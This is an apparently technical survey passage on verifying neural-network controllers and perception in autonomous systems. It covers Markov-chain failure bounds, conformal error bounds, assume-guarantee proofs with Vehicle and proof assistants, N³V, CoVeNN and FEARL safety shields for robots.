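Matrix multiplication gives an exact answer when the sequence of scenarios is known. When it isn't, Watson and colleagues offer a rule that works for any number of repetitions. It needs a condition φ on the starting probabilities with two properties:

- If φ holds at the start of the scenario, the probability of failure during it is at most ε.
- If φ holds at the start and the system survives, φ holds again at the end.

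After *k* repetitions, the failure probability is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. The second property makes φ an invariant like those in the earlier proofs by induction, except that φ describes the probabilities of states instead of the states themselves.

Watson and colleagues illustrate the rule with a system that has two working states. From state 1, one run of the scenario leads to state 1 with probability 0.6, to state 2 with probability 0.2 and to failure with probability 0.2. From state 2, the corresponding probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The condition φ is that neither state has a probability above 0.7.

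The riskiest start that φ allows is (0.7, 0.3), because state 1 is more dangerous. From there, the failure probability is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17, so the paper's ε of 0.15 is too low for this start. The system survives and ends in state 1 with probability 0.48, and in state 2 with probability 0.35. Dividing both by the total survival probability, 0.83, gives (0.58, 0.42), so φ still holds. Starting from the opposite extreme, (0.3, 0.7), gives about (0.37, 0.63), so φ holds there too, as it does for every start in between.

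For ten repetitions, the bound is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 0.845. Multiplying the matrices gives the exact figure for this starting point, about 0.802. The bound is higher because it assumes the full 17% failure probability at every repetition, whereas the surviving systems soon settle into a mixture of states with a failure probability of about 14.4% per repetition.

The gap is modest here, but a bound of this form always approaches 1 unless ε is zero. For bright scenarios on the taxiway, Watson and colleagues could use ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of about 10% after ten scenarios and 47% after 64. If bright and dark scenarios may come in any order, ε has to be 0.306, and the bound exceeds 97% after ten. For the race car on tracks with only straights, they found a condition with ε = 0, so the bound stays at zero for any track length. For tracks of straights and right turns, ε is 0.13 and the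 bound passes 50% at the fifth segment. Watson and colleagues say that such figures should be treated with caution because their models are highly simplified.

### What a grid of states leaves out

The grid is one simplification, because the chain uses the same error probabilities for an aeroplane 10 centimetres from the line and one 1.5 metres away, which are both in the middle band. If most of the test images come from near the line, where TaxiNet performs best, the chain will underestimate the error probabilities for an aeroplane that is mostly near the edge of the band.

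Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, address both this problem and limited data. They replace each probability with an interval, and the model checker uses the values in the intervals that make the system least safe. The intervals allow for sampling error and for changes in the detector's performance within each grid cell, which the researchers estimate by fitting a curve to the data. They tested the method on automatic emergency braking, using an artificial detector and the neural object detector YOLO11 in a driving simulator. The intervals gave cautious estimates of safety in these tests, while simpler models did not.

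A coarse grid can make the guaranteed success probability much too conservative. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar interval model for a simulated agent that has to reach a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. The guaranteed success probability was only 0.036 with square cells 1 unit wide, 0.695 with cells 0.75 units wide, and 0.9998 with cells half a unit wide. Other experiments in the paper with half-unit cells gave much lower guarantees, such as 0.69, so the exact figures need some caution. But the agent reached the waypoint every time in four sets of test runs, so the guarantee from the coarsest grid was evidently far below the actual success rate.

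Peper and colleagues also examine whether the measurements still apply in a new environment. Before deployment, engineers collect fresh data there and estimate the new error probabilities. From those data, they compute the probability that the true values lie inside the old intervals. This produces a two-layer guarantee, such as 70% confidence that the agent succeeds with a probability of at least 0.58.

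The method gave confidence values between 0.65 and 0.78 for four datasets from the original environment, and zero for ten environments in which the estimates had a constant bias. This test was easy because the agent's success rate in the ten biased environments was between 2.5% and 50.5%, so a few ordinary trial runs would also have revealed the problem. Peper and colleagues excluded environments with smaller biases because they were not certain whether these fell outside the model. The reported confidence values are medians over all the cells, but the paper's theorem supports only a more conservative calculation.

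### Error bounds from calibration runs

A different approach measures how large the network's errors get and assumes nothing else about them, so the rest of the analysis can use ordinary reachable sets. It needs neither the grid of probabilities nor the assumption that frames are independent.

The statistical tool is *conformal prediction*. Suppose engineers have measured 99 errors and sorted them by size. If a new error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, whatever distribution the errors follow. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest measured error. In general, with *N* measured errors and an allowed failure probability *α*, the bound is the measured error whose rank is (*N* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

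Successive frames of one run don't fit this description, because they resemble each other more than they resemble frames from other runs. One remedy is to compute a separate bound for each time step and add up the bounds' chances of failure. But for a run of 90 steps and an overall failure probability of 5%, each bound could have only about a 0.06% chance of failing. The method would need at least 1,799 runs to give any finite bound, and the bounds would be very loose.

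*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead takes the largest error in each run as one measurement. The frames within a run can then be correlated in any way, as long as the runs are independent. This answers the objection that undermines the Markov chain, but each run supplies only one measurement, however many frames it contains.

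A single bound for the whole run would still be looser than necessary in most places, because a network may be accurate almost everywhere and poor in one place. Waite and colleagues divide the state space into regions and compute a bound for each, using the largest error that each run produced in that region. If there are seven regions and the allowed overall failure probability is 5%, each region is allowed a failure probability of about 0.7%. If 1,500 runs pass through a region, its bound is the tenth-largest of their 1,500 maximum errors.

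The tool then computes reachable sets. For each region the state may be in, it allows any estimation error up to that region's bound and applies the known controller and dynamics to every possibility. A run can leave the computed sets only if some earlier error exceeds its bound, which happens in at most 5% of runs. The system therefore stays inside the sets for the entire run with a probability of at least 95%.

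The choice of regions affects how tight the sets are. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, December 2025) chooses them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far. The algorithm favours small bounds in places the system visits often, and early in the run, because early errors have more time to grow. The paper uses separate runs to choose the regions and to compute the bounds, because fitting both to the same data would weaken the guarantee. It also allows different regions to have different failure probabilities.

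### A car on a hill and a car in a corner

Geng and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. In Mountain Car, a standard machine learning exercise, a car with a weak engine must roll back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. One neural network estimates the car's position from a picture, and a second controls the engine. The researchers blurred the pictures to imitate a degraded camera, which made the errors in the position estimates much larger in some positions than in others.

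The second system is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner in a corridor. A network reads 21 laser measurements, and a filter combines its estimates over time. The controller then steers fully left or right, depending on which side of its intended path the car appears to be on. Most of the errors occur near the corner.

For each system, the researchers simulated 4,000 runs and kept half for testing. They compared their bounds with those of an existing method, which depend on time instead of position. The table shows the results with the smallest reachable sets for each method. Sizes are total width over 90 steps for Mountain Car and total area over 50 steps for the racing car.

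| System and type of bound | Size of reachable sets | Test runs within the error bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, seven regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car, time-based | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car, nine regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 212.5 hours |
| Racing car, time-based | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 195.5 hours |

On Mountain Car, the regions made the reachable sets 21% smaller, but the computation took more than five times as long. When a reachable set crosses the border between two regions, the tool has to follow both possibilities separately, so more regions mean more branches. With two or three regions, the sets were larger than the best time-based ones, and they became smaller only with four or more.

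On the racing car, the sets were only 0.5% smaller. The smallest possible distance to a wall, which matters most for safety, was slightly larger, at 20.95 centimetres compared with 19.82 centimetres for the time-based bounds in the table. The method's error bounds also held in more of the test runs. Allowing for a separate failure in every region makes the overall guarantee stricter than the 95% the researchers asked for, so tighter bounds may be possible.

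Most of the branching comes from the steering. When the reachable set includes positions on both sides of the intended path, the tool has to consider both full left and full right steering. Geng and colleagues limit the growth by merging similar branches into one larger set. With a limit of 25 branches per step, the computation took 49 hours and guaranteed a distance of only 9 centimetres. With a limit of 100, it took 109 hours and guaranteed the full 20.95 centimetres. Raising the limit to 500 increased the time to 336 hours but did not improve the guaranteed distance, because the car is closest to the wall before the number of branches becomes large.

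### How much data the bounds need

A 95% guarantee is weak for a vehicle, and strengthening it takes a lot of data. If the allowed failure probability were one in 100,000, split equally among seven regions, each region's share would be one in 700,000. The method would then need about 700,000 runs through each region to give any finite bound, whereas testing the whole system directly would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

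Direct testing also works well with smaller datasets. Geng and colleagues used 1,000 runs to compute the racing car's bounds. If none of those runs hit a wall, that count alone would give 95% confidence that the collision rate is below about 0.3%, a much tighter bound than 5%. The reachable sets add information about where the car can be at each moment and how close it can come to a wall. Waite and colleagues suggest using such sets to monitor a system or to plan around other vehicles, tasks for which a collision rate alone would be of little use.

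Besides matching the weather and light, the calibration runs in both papers must use the same controller and the same distribution of starting positions as the final system. A new controller would take the car to different places, where the network might make larger errors, so the engineers would have to collect new runs even if the network had not changed. Waite and colleagues leave the use of data from a different controller to future work. A confusion matrix can be reused with a new controller if its cells are small enough for the errors to depend only on the cell, but its users have to assume that successive errors are independent.

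The starting positions matter because the 95% is an average over them. If 4% of runs start in one corner of the permitted area, the network could exceed its bounds in all of those runs and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee would not protect an operator who always starts the car in that corner.

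## Proving the neural controller and the physics separately

Engineers have to measure a camera network's errors because nobody can specify all the images it will receive. A neural controller that receives two or three numbers, such as a distance and a speed, is easier to verify because its possible inputs form a simple box, and a neural network verifier can prove facts about every point in that box. Engineers then have to connect those facts to how the vehicle moves.

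Daggitt and colleagues, who write the whole system as W(S(N)), make this connection through a property ψ of the network N alone. To prove that the system has the safety property Φ, they prove two things:

ψ(N)

for every function *f*, ψ(*f*) ⇒ Φ(W(S(*f*)))

A neural network verifier proves the upper line, which doesn't involve physics. People prove the lower line in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The lower line covers any function *f* that satisfies ψ, so its proof doesn't depend on the network's weights. Substituting N for *f* then gives Φ(W(S(N))). This is the basic assume-guarantee rule, with ψ as the assumption. If engineers retrain the network, they only have to rerun the verifier.

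### The car in a crosswind

The crosswind problem dates from 1990, when Boyer, Green and Moore solved it with a hand-written controller. A car drives along a straight road 6 units wide while the wind pushes it sideways. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre of the road. The network receives the current reading *x*₀ and the previous reading *x*₁, and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. In each time step, the model updates four quantities:

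- The wind speed changes by some amount *d*, which is at most 1 in either direction.
- The position changes by the car's sideways velocity plus the new wind speed.
- The sensor reports the new position with an error of at most 0.25.
- The velocity changes by the network's output.

The property ψ is that whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

|N(*x*₀, *x*₁) + 2*x*₀ − *x*₁| < 1.25

To see why this is enough, let *p*₀ be the car's current position and *p*₁ its previous one. The car moved by *p*₀ − *p*₁ in the last step. In the next step it will move by the same amount again, plus the network's correction and the change in the wind:

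next position = *p*₀ + (*p*₀ − *p*₁) + N(*x*₀, *x*₁) + *d* = 2*p*₀ − *p*₁ + N(*x*₀, *x*₁) + *d*

The network sees readings instead of positions. If the two sensor errors are *e*₀ and *e*₁, then *p*₀ = *x*₀ − *e*₀ and *p*₁ = *x*₁ − *e*₁, so

next position = [N(*x*₀, *x*₁) + 2*x*₀ − *x*₁] − 2*e*₀ + *e*₁ + *d*

ψ guarantees that the bracket is less than 1.25 in absolute value. The sensor errors contribute at most 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind at most 1. The car's next position is therefore less than 3 units from the centre, so it is still on the road. The next sensor reading is less than 3.25, so ψ applies again at the following step, and the same argument holds at every later step. The induction can start with the car at rest in the middle of the road in still air.

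A network that always output −2*x*₀ + *x*₁ would make the bracket zero and keep the car within 1.75 units of the centre. The limit of 1.25 in ψ is the rest of the road's half-width, and it leaves room for other goals, such as a smoother ride. If the readings are 0.5 and then 1, this formula gives −1.5, but ψ permits any output between −2.75 and −0.25.

In the same sum, a sensor error bound of ε uses up 3ε of the half-width, so the network's tolerance is 3 − 1 − 3ε. If the error bound were two-thirds of a unit, the tolerance would be zero and no network could satisfy the resulting property.

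Like most hand-written assumptions, ψ rules out some safe networks. For example, a network that outputs the ideal correction for readings up to 2 and nonsense beyond that violates ψ, but the car never leaves the road because its readings never exceed 2.

The model is also very simple. It limits how fast the wind can change but not how strong it can get, and it lets the car's sideways velocity grow to match. It also records positions only once per time step, so the theorem doesn't cover where the car goes between steps.

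### One specification for three kinds of tool

The two halves of the proof are only useful together if they refer to the same ψ, and this is harder to ensure than it looks. The proof about the car uses distances from the centre of the road. The network was trained on rescaled inputs, in which −4 becomes 0 and 4 becomes 1. In the network's own units, the limit of 3.25 becomes 0.90625, and the inequality in ψ becomes

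2.75 < *y* + 16*z*₀ − 8*z*₁ < 5.25

where *z*₀ and *z*₁ are the rescaled readings and *y* is the output. A road engineer would struggle to recognise this as a statement about a car. For an image network, a similar translation could involve tens of thousands of inputs.

In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) call this mismatch the *embedding gap*. Neither neural network verifiers nor proof assistants can close it alone. The verifiers can't reason about a car's motion over an unlimited number of steps. Proof assistants can, but the largest network anyone had verified purely inside one had a few hundred neurons. Engineers also need a third form of ψ to train the network, since networks rarely learn such a property from data alone. They usually wrote the specification separately for each tool and judged informally that the versions agreed.

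Vehicle is a small programming language for writing ψ once, in meaningful units, together with the rescaling function. Its compiler produces three things from this text:

- a *loss function* for training, which measures how far the network is from satisfying ψ
- queries for the neural network verifier Marabou, in the network's own units
- a statement of ψ for the proof assistant

For the crosswind car, the compiler generates two Marabou queries, one for each side of the inequality. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into sensor readings. Training with the loss function makes the network more likely to pass verification but doesn't guarantee it, so the verifier still has to check the trained network.

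Proof assistants such as Agda and Rocq also distinguish between true-or-false values that a program can compute, such as whether a reading is positive, and propositions that someone has to prove, such as "ψ holds for all readings". Machine learning engineers seldom make this distinction, so the compiler infers which kind each expression needs to be.

Early versions of Vehicle worked only with Agda. Daggitt and colleagues added support for Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, an industrial system used in finance, and proved the crosswind theorem in all four. Each connection took fewer than 1,000 lines of compiler code, compared with about 60,000 for the parts that handle training and verification. A team can therefore choose whichever proof assistant has the best library for its physics.

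Vehicle can verify only what Marabou can. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so if a specification multiplies two unknown quantities, Vehicle rejects it and shows where the problem is.

### A controller that chooses drug doses

The choice of proof assistant mattered for Daggitt and colleagues' main case study, a device that administers the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network chooses the next dose from the drug's concentration in the patient's blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit. It changes continuously and peaks some time after each dose, so checking it only at each dose would miss the peaks.

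In a standard simplified model of the body, a dose *D* adds the following to the concentration after time *t*:

C(*D*, *t*) = *D* *k*ₐ / (V(*k*ₐ − *k*ₑ)) × (e^(−*k*ₑ*t*) − e^(−*k*ₐ*t*))

Here *k*ₐ and *k*ₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume of blood. This contribution rises, peaks at time *t*\* = ln(*k*ₐ/*k*ₑ)/(*k*ₐ − *k*ₑ), and then falls. The property ψ is

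current concentration + C(chosen dose, *t*\*) ≤ safe limit

The device must wait at least *t*\* between doses, so all earlier doses are past their peaks when it gives a new one. From then on, their combined contribution can only fall, and the new dose never adds more than its own peak. By ψ, the earlier doses' contribution at the time of the new dose plus the new dose's peak is within the limit, so the actual concentration is too. This sum slightly overestimates the highest concentration, because the earlier doses contribute most at the start and the new one contributes most later. Induction on the number of doses extends the argument to treatments of any length.

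For example, the specification the researchers exported to Rocq uses *k*ₐ = 4.5, *k*ₑ = 3.5, a volume of 10 and a limit of 30. With these values, each unit of drug adds about 0.0415 to the concentration at its peak. If the concentration is already 10, the network may output any dose up to about 480.

The model's exponentials become constants once the patient's rates are fixed, so ψ is linear and Marabou can check it. The constants are irrational, so Vehicle uses rounded bounds, and Rocq proves that the bounds are correct. The researchers trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and Marabou verified it. The rest of the proof is about 1,200 lines of Rocq and uses roughly 200 definitions and lemmas from existing libraries. Agda would have been a poor choice because its standard library has no standard version of the real numbers.

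The Rocq proof works for any positive, unequal absorption and elimination rates. The Marabou result applies only to the values in the query, so a patient with different rates would need a new run of the verifier but no new proof.

The theorem rules out overdoses but not ineffective treatment, since a network that always gave almost no drug would also satisfy ψ. The exported file also has a small discrepancy, because Marabou has trouble with strict inequalities and the researchers had to adapt the specification. When the concentration is above 99% of the limit, the file requires only that the dose be below 0.001. This requirement alone would allow the concentration to exceed the limit by about 0.00004, which is medically trivial but still more than the theorem as stated allows.

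### What the proof assistant takes on trust

Rocq checks every line of the argument about the patient's body, but it accepts Marabou's result as an axiom without checking it. If a bug in Marabou made it miss a counterexample, Rocq would accept a proof that a dangerous device is safe.

When Marabou finishes verifying a network, Vehicle stores the result with a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the network file. Agda and Rocq can call Vehicle to compare this hash with the current file, so a proof fails if somebody has retrained the network without verifying it again. The Isabelle/HOL and Imandra versions don't yet have this check.

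Users also have to trust the translations. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues used Agda to prove that the loss function and the verifier queries preserve the specification's meaning. Daggitt and colleagues proved the translation into proof assistants correct only on paper, assuming that Vehicle's type checker and related parts work correctly. They consider the risk of a mismatch low because the language is small.

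Rounding is another gap. Vehicle treats the network's arithmetic as exact, while a real device stores numbers with 4 to 32 bits of precision. A network that satisfies ψ by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic could violate it on the device.

Proof-producing verifiers could make the unchecked axiom unnecessary. Imandra already has a checker for their proofs, though Vehicle doesn't use it yet. Producing the proofs is harder. Elboher and colleagues point out that verifiers increasingly rely on simplified networks to handle realistic sizes, but existing proof-producing verifiers don't support this. Their framework proves the simplified network correct and separately proves that the simplification is valid.

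### Taking ψ from an existing safety proof

The researchers derived ψ by hand for the crosswind car and the dosing device. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) had earlier shown how to obtain it from safety proofs that control engineers have already written.

Differential dynamic logic is a language for reasoning about programs that interact with continuous motion. Engineers use it to prove the safety of a *control envelope*, which lists the actions that are safe in each state without choosing between them. For a car that follows another at constant speed, the proof relies on an invariant: the gap must be large enough for the car to avoid a collision by braking fully. If the gap is *p*, the closing speed is *u* and the maximum braking is B, this means

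*u*² ≤ 2B*p*

Full braking is always allowed. Any other acceleration is allowed if the car avoids a collision during the next control interval and still satisfies the condition at the end of it.

An existing tool, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into a formula that relates states to permitted actions. The property ψ is that the network chooses a permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant. If a verifier proves ψ, the network can take only actions that the engineers have already proved safe, so the original guarantee holds for an unlimited time.

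Ordinary verifiers accept only linear constraints, so they can't handle the *u*² term directly. Teuber and colleagues built a tool, N³V, that encloses each curve between straight lines and sends the resulting linear queries to an existing verifier. This approximation can produce false alarms, so N³V checks each flagged region exactly. Within such a region, every ReLU neuron stays on one side of zero, so the network reduces to a linear formula. The exact solver therefore handles only the network's few inputs rather than its hundreds of neurons.

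They tried this on a cruise controller with four layers of 64 neurons. About 3% of its inputs led to unsafe actions. In one case, the network chose wrongly at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25, and the car crashed. Full braking would have needed only 25²/200, or about 3.1, so the crash was avoidable. The researchers trained the network further, starting some runs where N³V had found failures. After two rounds, N³V proved it safe except at gaps below 0.08, where a simple emergency brake could take over.

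Their largest test concerned networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each has six hidden layers of 45 neurons, or 270 in total. The researchers reused a published envelope and considered intruders in level flight, between 6 and 40 seconds from a possible collision. They analysed eight cases, which differ in the advice that the pilot received previously:

| Previous advice | Result | Time |
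|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 hours |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 hours |
| Climb or descend at a stated minimum rate (six cases) | All unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each |

In one unsafe case, the pilot has been advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then switches to advising a descent, and six seconds later the aircraft nearly collide. For each unsafe case, N³V listed every region of inputs that leads to unsafe advice. The number of regions ranged from 5,259 to 49,428.

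The two safe results don't cover the advice "clear of conflict", which the researchers left out of the analysis, and they fail if the intruder is climbing or descending. A partial analysis of such intruders found dangerous advice in both cases.

A third experiment shows that this kind of analysis can find potential failures that testing misses. The researchers trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash. N³V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The failures required particular sequences of gusts, which the random wind in the tests almost never produced.

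Teuber and colleagues proved on paper that the whole system is safe if the network passes its check, but no program checked that the network and physics proofs fitted together in each case study. Vehicle, which Teuber helped extend in 2026, checks this automatically. However, it can't use N³V for now, because N³V doesn't yet support the current standard format for verifier queries. Engineers therefore have to choose between having a program check that the proofs fit together and verifying properties that involve squares, such as stopping distances.

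### Splitting the network itself

All these controllers are small. For larger networks, the verifier may run out of memory before it proves anything. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Hai Duong and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) addresses this with a tool, CoVeNN, that cuts a network into consecutive blocks and verifies them one at a time. The guarantee about one block's outputs becomes the assumption about the next block's inputs.

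Each assumption gives a lower and an upper limit for every signal that passes between two blocks. The difficulty is choosing the limits, as a small example from the paper shows. A network has two inputs, and the goal is to prove that its first output is always larger than its second. Two signals pass between its two blocks:

1. A quick estimate puts the signals within ±5 and ±10. These limits are certainly correct, but they are too loose to prove the property of the second block.
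2. CoVeNN searches for the most extreme signals that it can actually produce, and finds values within ±2 and ±4. These limits are probably too tight to be correct for every input.
3. It tries limits in between, ±3 and ±5. The verifier can't prove them, but it reports how far each one would have to move.
4. CoVeNN loosens the limits to ±4 and ±7. The verifier can prove these for the first block, and they are tight enough to prove the property of the second.

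Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks with 20 properties each, on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and with a limit of one hour per property. Four are ResNets, which classify images, and three are VAEs, which compress and reconstruct images. The table compares the verifier NeuralSAT on its own with two versions of CoVeNN that use NeuralSAT for each block. One version uses only the quick estimates, and the other refines them as in the example.

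| Network | Layers | Neurons | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN, quick estimates | CoVeNN, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet6 | 20 | 283,000 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet12 | 38 | 627,000 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet18 | 56 | 700,000 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| ResNet36 | 110 | 1,032,000 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| VAE base | 20 | 43,000 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| VAE wide | 20 | 86,000 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| VAE deep | 28 | 44,000 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
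| Total of 140 | | | 14 | 45 | 95 |

CoVeNN proved almost seven times as many properties as NeuralSAT alone and never split a network into more than three blocks. The improvement comes mostly from saving memory. CoVeNN didn't split the smallest ResNet, which NeuralSAT could already handle, and proved the same number of properties on it as NeuralSAT did. A graphics card with more memory would presumably narrow the gap on some of the other networks. CoVeNN can prove that a property holds but can't show that one is false.

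The largest network has a million neurons and the collision-avoidance networks have 270, but the properties proved for them are very different. Duong and colleagues proved that small changes to one particular image don't change the result much, while Teuber and colleagues had to cover every combination of height, speed and time in the permitted range. Proving a ψ for a controller requires covering a whole range in this way, so CoVeNN's results don't show that it could do this for a network with a million neurons. The limits between CoVeNN's blocks also have no physical meaning, unlike ψ, which an engineer can read and question.

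### What an unlimited horizon costs

Automatic closed-loop tools require much less work from their users, who supply only the network, the equations of motion and a range of starting states. Users don't have to find ψ or write an induction proof, but the guarantees usually cover a limited time.

Teuber and colleagues compared the two approaches on their retrained cruise controller. They gave four closed-loop tools only 0.009% of the states that N³V covered:

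| Tool | Share of states | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 0.009% | Safe for 0.1 seconds | 711 seconds |
| JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR | 0.009% | Undecided | – |
| N³V | 100% | Safe for an unlimited time | 124 seconds |

This is an extreme case. Closed-loop tools can verify some cruise controllers, and all four tools in the 2026 competition quickly proved a different one safe for 5 seconds. N³V's time also excludes the work of proving the envelope safe, although engineers do this only once and can reuse the proof after retraining.

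The researchers also tried to get an unlimited guarantee from NNV by using it to show that the car never leaves the invariant. NNV couldn't represent the invariant's curved edge, so they had to leave out states close to it, where a wrong decision is most dangerous. With some settings, this method passed even the original network that had caused crashes.

A compositional proof is therefore the better choice when a system must run indefinitely and its physics is simple enough for someone to find an invariant. A closed-loop tool may be the only practical option for a manoeuvre that lasts a few seconds, or for a machine whose equations nobody has studied to find an invariant.

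*Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) automates some of the manual work. The method starts from a proposed invariant made of boxes of states. For each box, a neural network verifier computes bounds on the controller's output, which serve as ψ. Z3, a general-purpose solver, then checks whether every output within those bounds keeps the system inside the invariant. If not, the method cuts the box in half along each dimension and tries again.

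For the crosswind car, this method bounds only the output and loses the link between the readings and the correction, so one large box would prove nothing. Even if the network computed the ideal correction exactly, each box would have to be less than about 0.42 units wide for the total to stay below 1.25. Repeatedly halving each reading's range would reach that width at 16 parts per reading, or 256 boxes. A computer can check these quickly, but a controller with six inputs would need about 17 million boxes at the same resolution. The hand-written ψ keeps the link between the readings and the correction, so it needs only two queries.

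## Putting symbols between foundation models and robot motion

Many newer robots have no separate controller like the ones in these proofs. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the red block in the bowl", and outputs movements directly. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the usual design, in which an image encoder turns the images into lists of numbers, a large language model combines these with the instruction and the state of the robot's body, and a decoder turns the result into commands such as joint torques or gripper velocities.

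A vision-language-action model has no internal signal with a known meaning, such as TaxiNet's "metres from the centreline", so engineers have nowhere inside it to state a contract. A contract for the whole model would have to relate every possible image and sentence to a torque. Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026) add in *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* that many of these systems give engineers few ways to state what a robot must not do, or to audit whether it obeys.

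Some researchers have therefore redesigned the robot so that something with a known meaning sits between the large model and the motors.

### A small network that chooses the action

Corsi and colleagues' system, FEARL, splits the robot's decision-making between a large model and a small *safety network*. The large model takes the image and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers, the *context* *z*. The safety network, which has two layers of 32 neurons, takes *z* and readings *s* from simple sensors, and it alone chooses the action.

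Engineers write the safety properties in terms of *s*. The indoor robot measures 11 distances with a laser and can turn left, turn right or go forward. One property forbids "forward" when the three distances straight ahead are all 0.2 metres or less. The general form is:

for every *z* with entries between −1 and 1, if *s* is in the danger region R, then S(*s*, *z*) is not a forbidden action

The large model's last step applies tanh, a function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the property covers every vector the model can output. If the model misclassifies a wall as an open door, it may send a context that normally leads the safety network to go forward, but a network that satisfies the property will not go forward while the three distances are short. The safety network's contract assumes only that *z* lies in the box, and tanh guarantees this for any model, so engineers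 could replace only the large model without repeating the proof.

The check can fail on a robot that is safe in practice, because the safety network must satisfy the safety property even for contexts that the large model never produces. Corsi and colleagues' verifier therefore divides the network's inputs into a region where the property is certified and the rest. In the rest, a *shield* checks each action as the robot runs and replaces unsafe ones.

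They tested FEARL on a simple two-dimensional game, an indoor robot and a four-legged outdoor robot, all in simulation. One version of the indoor robot used SmolVLA, an existing vision-language-action model, as its large model:

| Task | Certified share of inputs | Violation rate without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 99.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.09% |
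| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 0.74% |

With the shield on, no version violated a property. Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small, which is fair for three of the rows, but the SmolVLA robot's success rate fell by 12 percentage points even though the shield replaced only about one action in 90. Episodes can last 500 steps, so a long one might include five or six replaced actions.

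The SmolVLA robot also had a larger certified region than the custom one, yet it needed the shield more than nine times as often. The certified share is a poor guide to how often the shield will interfere because it weights all combinations of inputs equally, whereas a robot spends most of its time in a few of them.

The researchers also ran an indoor version on a real robot for 18 episodes. The robot reached its goal in 11 of them and never collided. Without the shield, it also reached its goal in 11 but collided in five. The shield probably does reduce collisions, although 18 episodes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 15%.

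### What "certified" means when the verifier samples

The argument that the large model's errors don't matter depends on checking every *z*, which the verifier in these experiments does not do. FEARL extends ε-ProVe, a tool for mapping where a network is safe, which Marzari, Corsi and colleagues introduced in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023). Most verifiers compute a slightly larger set that encloses all the outputs, whereas ε-ProVe draws *n* random inputs from a region and records the range of their outputs, which is usually slightly narrower than the true range. If all the sampled outputs are safe, it certifies the region. If only some are, it splits the region and tries again on each piece.

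If all *n* samples are safe, the confidence that at least a fraction R of the region is safe is

1 − R^*n*

In simulation, Corsi and colleagues used 3,500 samples and R = 99.5%, so the chance of wrongly certifying any one region is about one in 42 million. For the real robot they used only 100 samples, which by the same formula gives 39% confidence for a single region. They report 97.6% overall, which would need further argument, such as averaging over many regions.

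Even at full confidence, up to 0.5% of the certified region may be unsafe, and the shield does not check actions there, so the large model's errors matter again. The samples are spread evenly over the box of contexts, but the model's outputs are not. If the unsafe part includes the contexts that the model produces in front of a particular kind of door, the robot could make the same mistake at every such door.

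Corsi and colleagues account for this in their bound on how often the shielded robot violates a property:

violation rate ≤ 0.005 × D × certified share

Here D is the density of the robot's inputs at the point it visits most, relative to an even spread over the box. If the custom indoor robot's inputs were spread evenly over a thousandth of the box, D would be 1,000 and the bound would be 0.005 × 1,000 × 0.789, or about 3.9, which is useless because no rate can exceed 1. That robot's safety network has 23 inputs, and the values it actually receives probably fill far less than a thousandth of the box. An exact verifier would avoid the problem. It may be feasible because the safety network has only 64 hidden neurons, against 300 in each ACAS Xu network, although the larger number of inputs would make verification harder.

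Even a perfect proof would also guarantee only what the property states. The rule forbids going forward only if all three central distances are short. The laser beams are 18 degrees apart, or about 6 centimetres at a range of 0.2 metres, so a chair leg might shorten only one of the readings. The rule would then permit the robot to drive into it. On the real robot, the software also replaces a missing laser reading with the maximum range of 3 metres, so a surface that returns no signal is treated as open space.

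### Writing down every valid action

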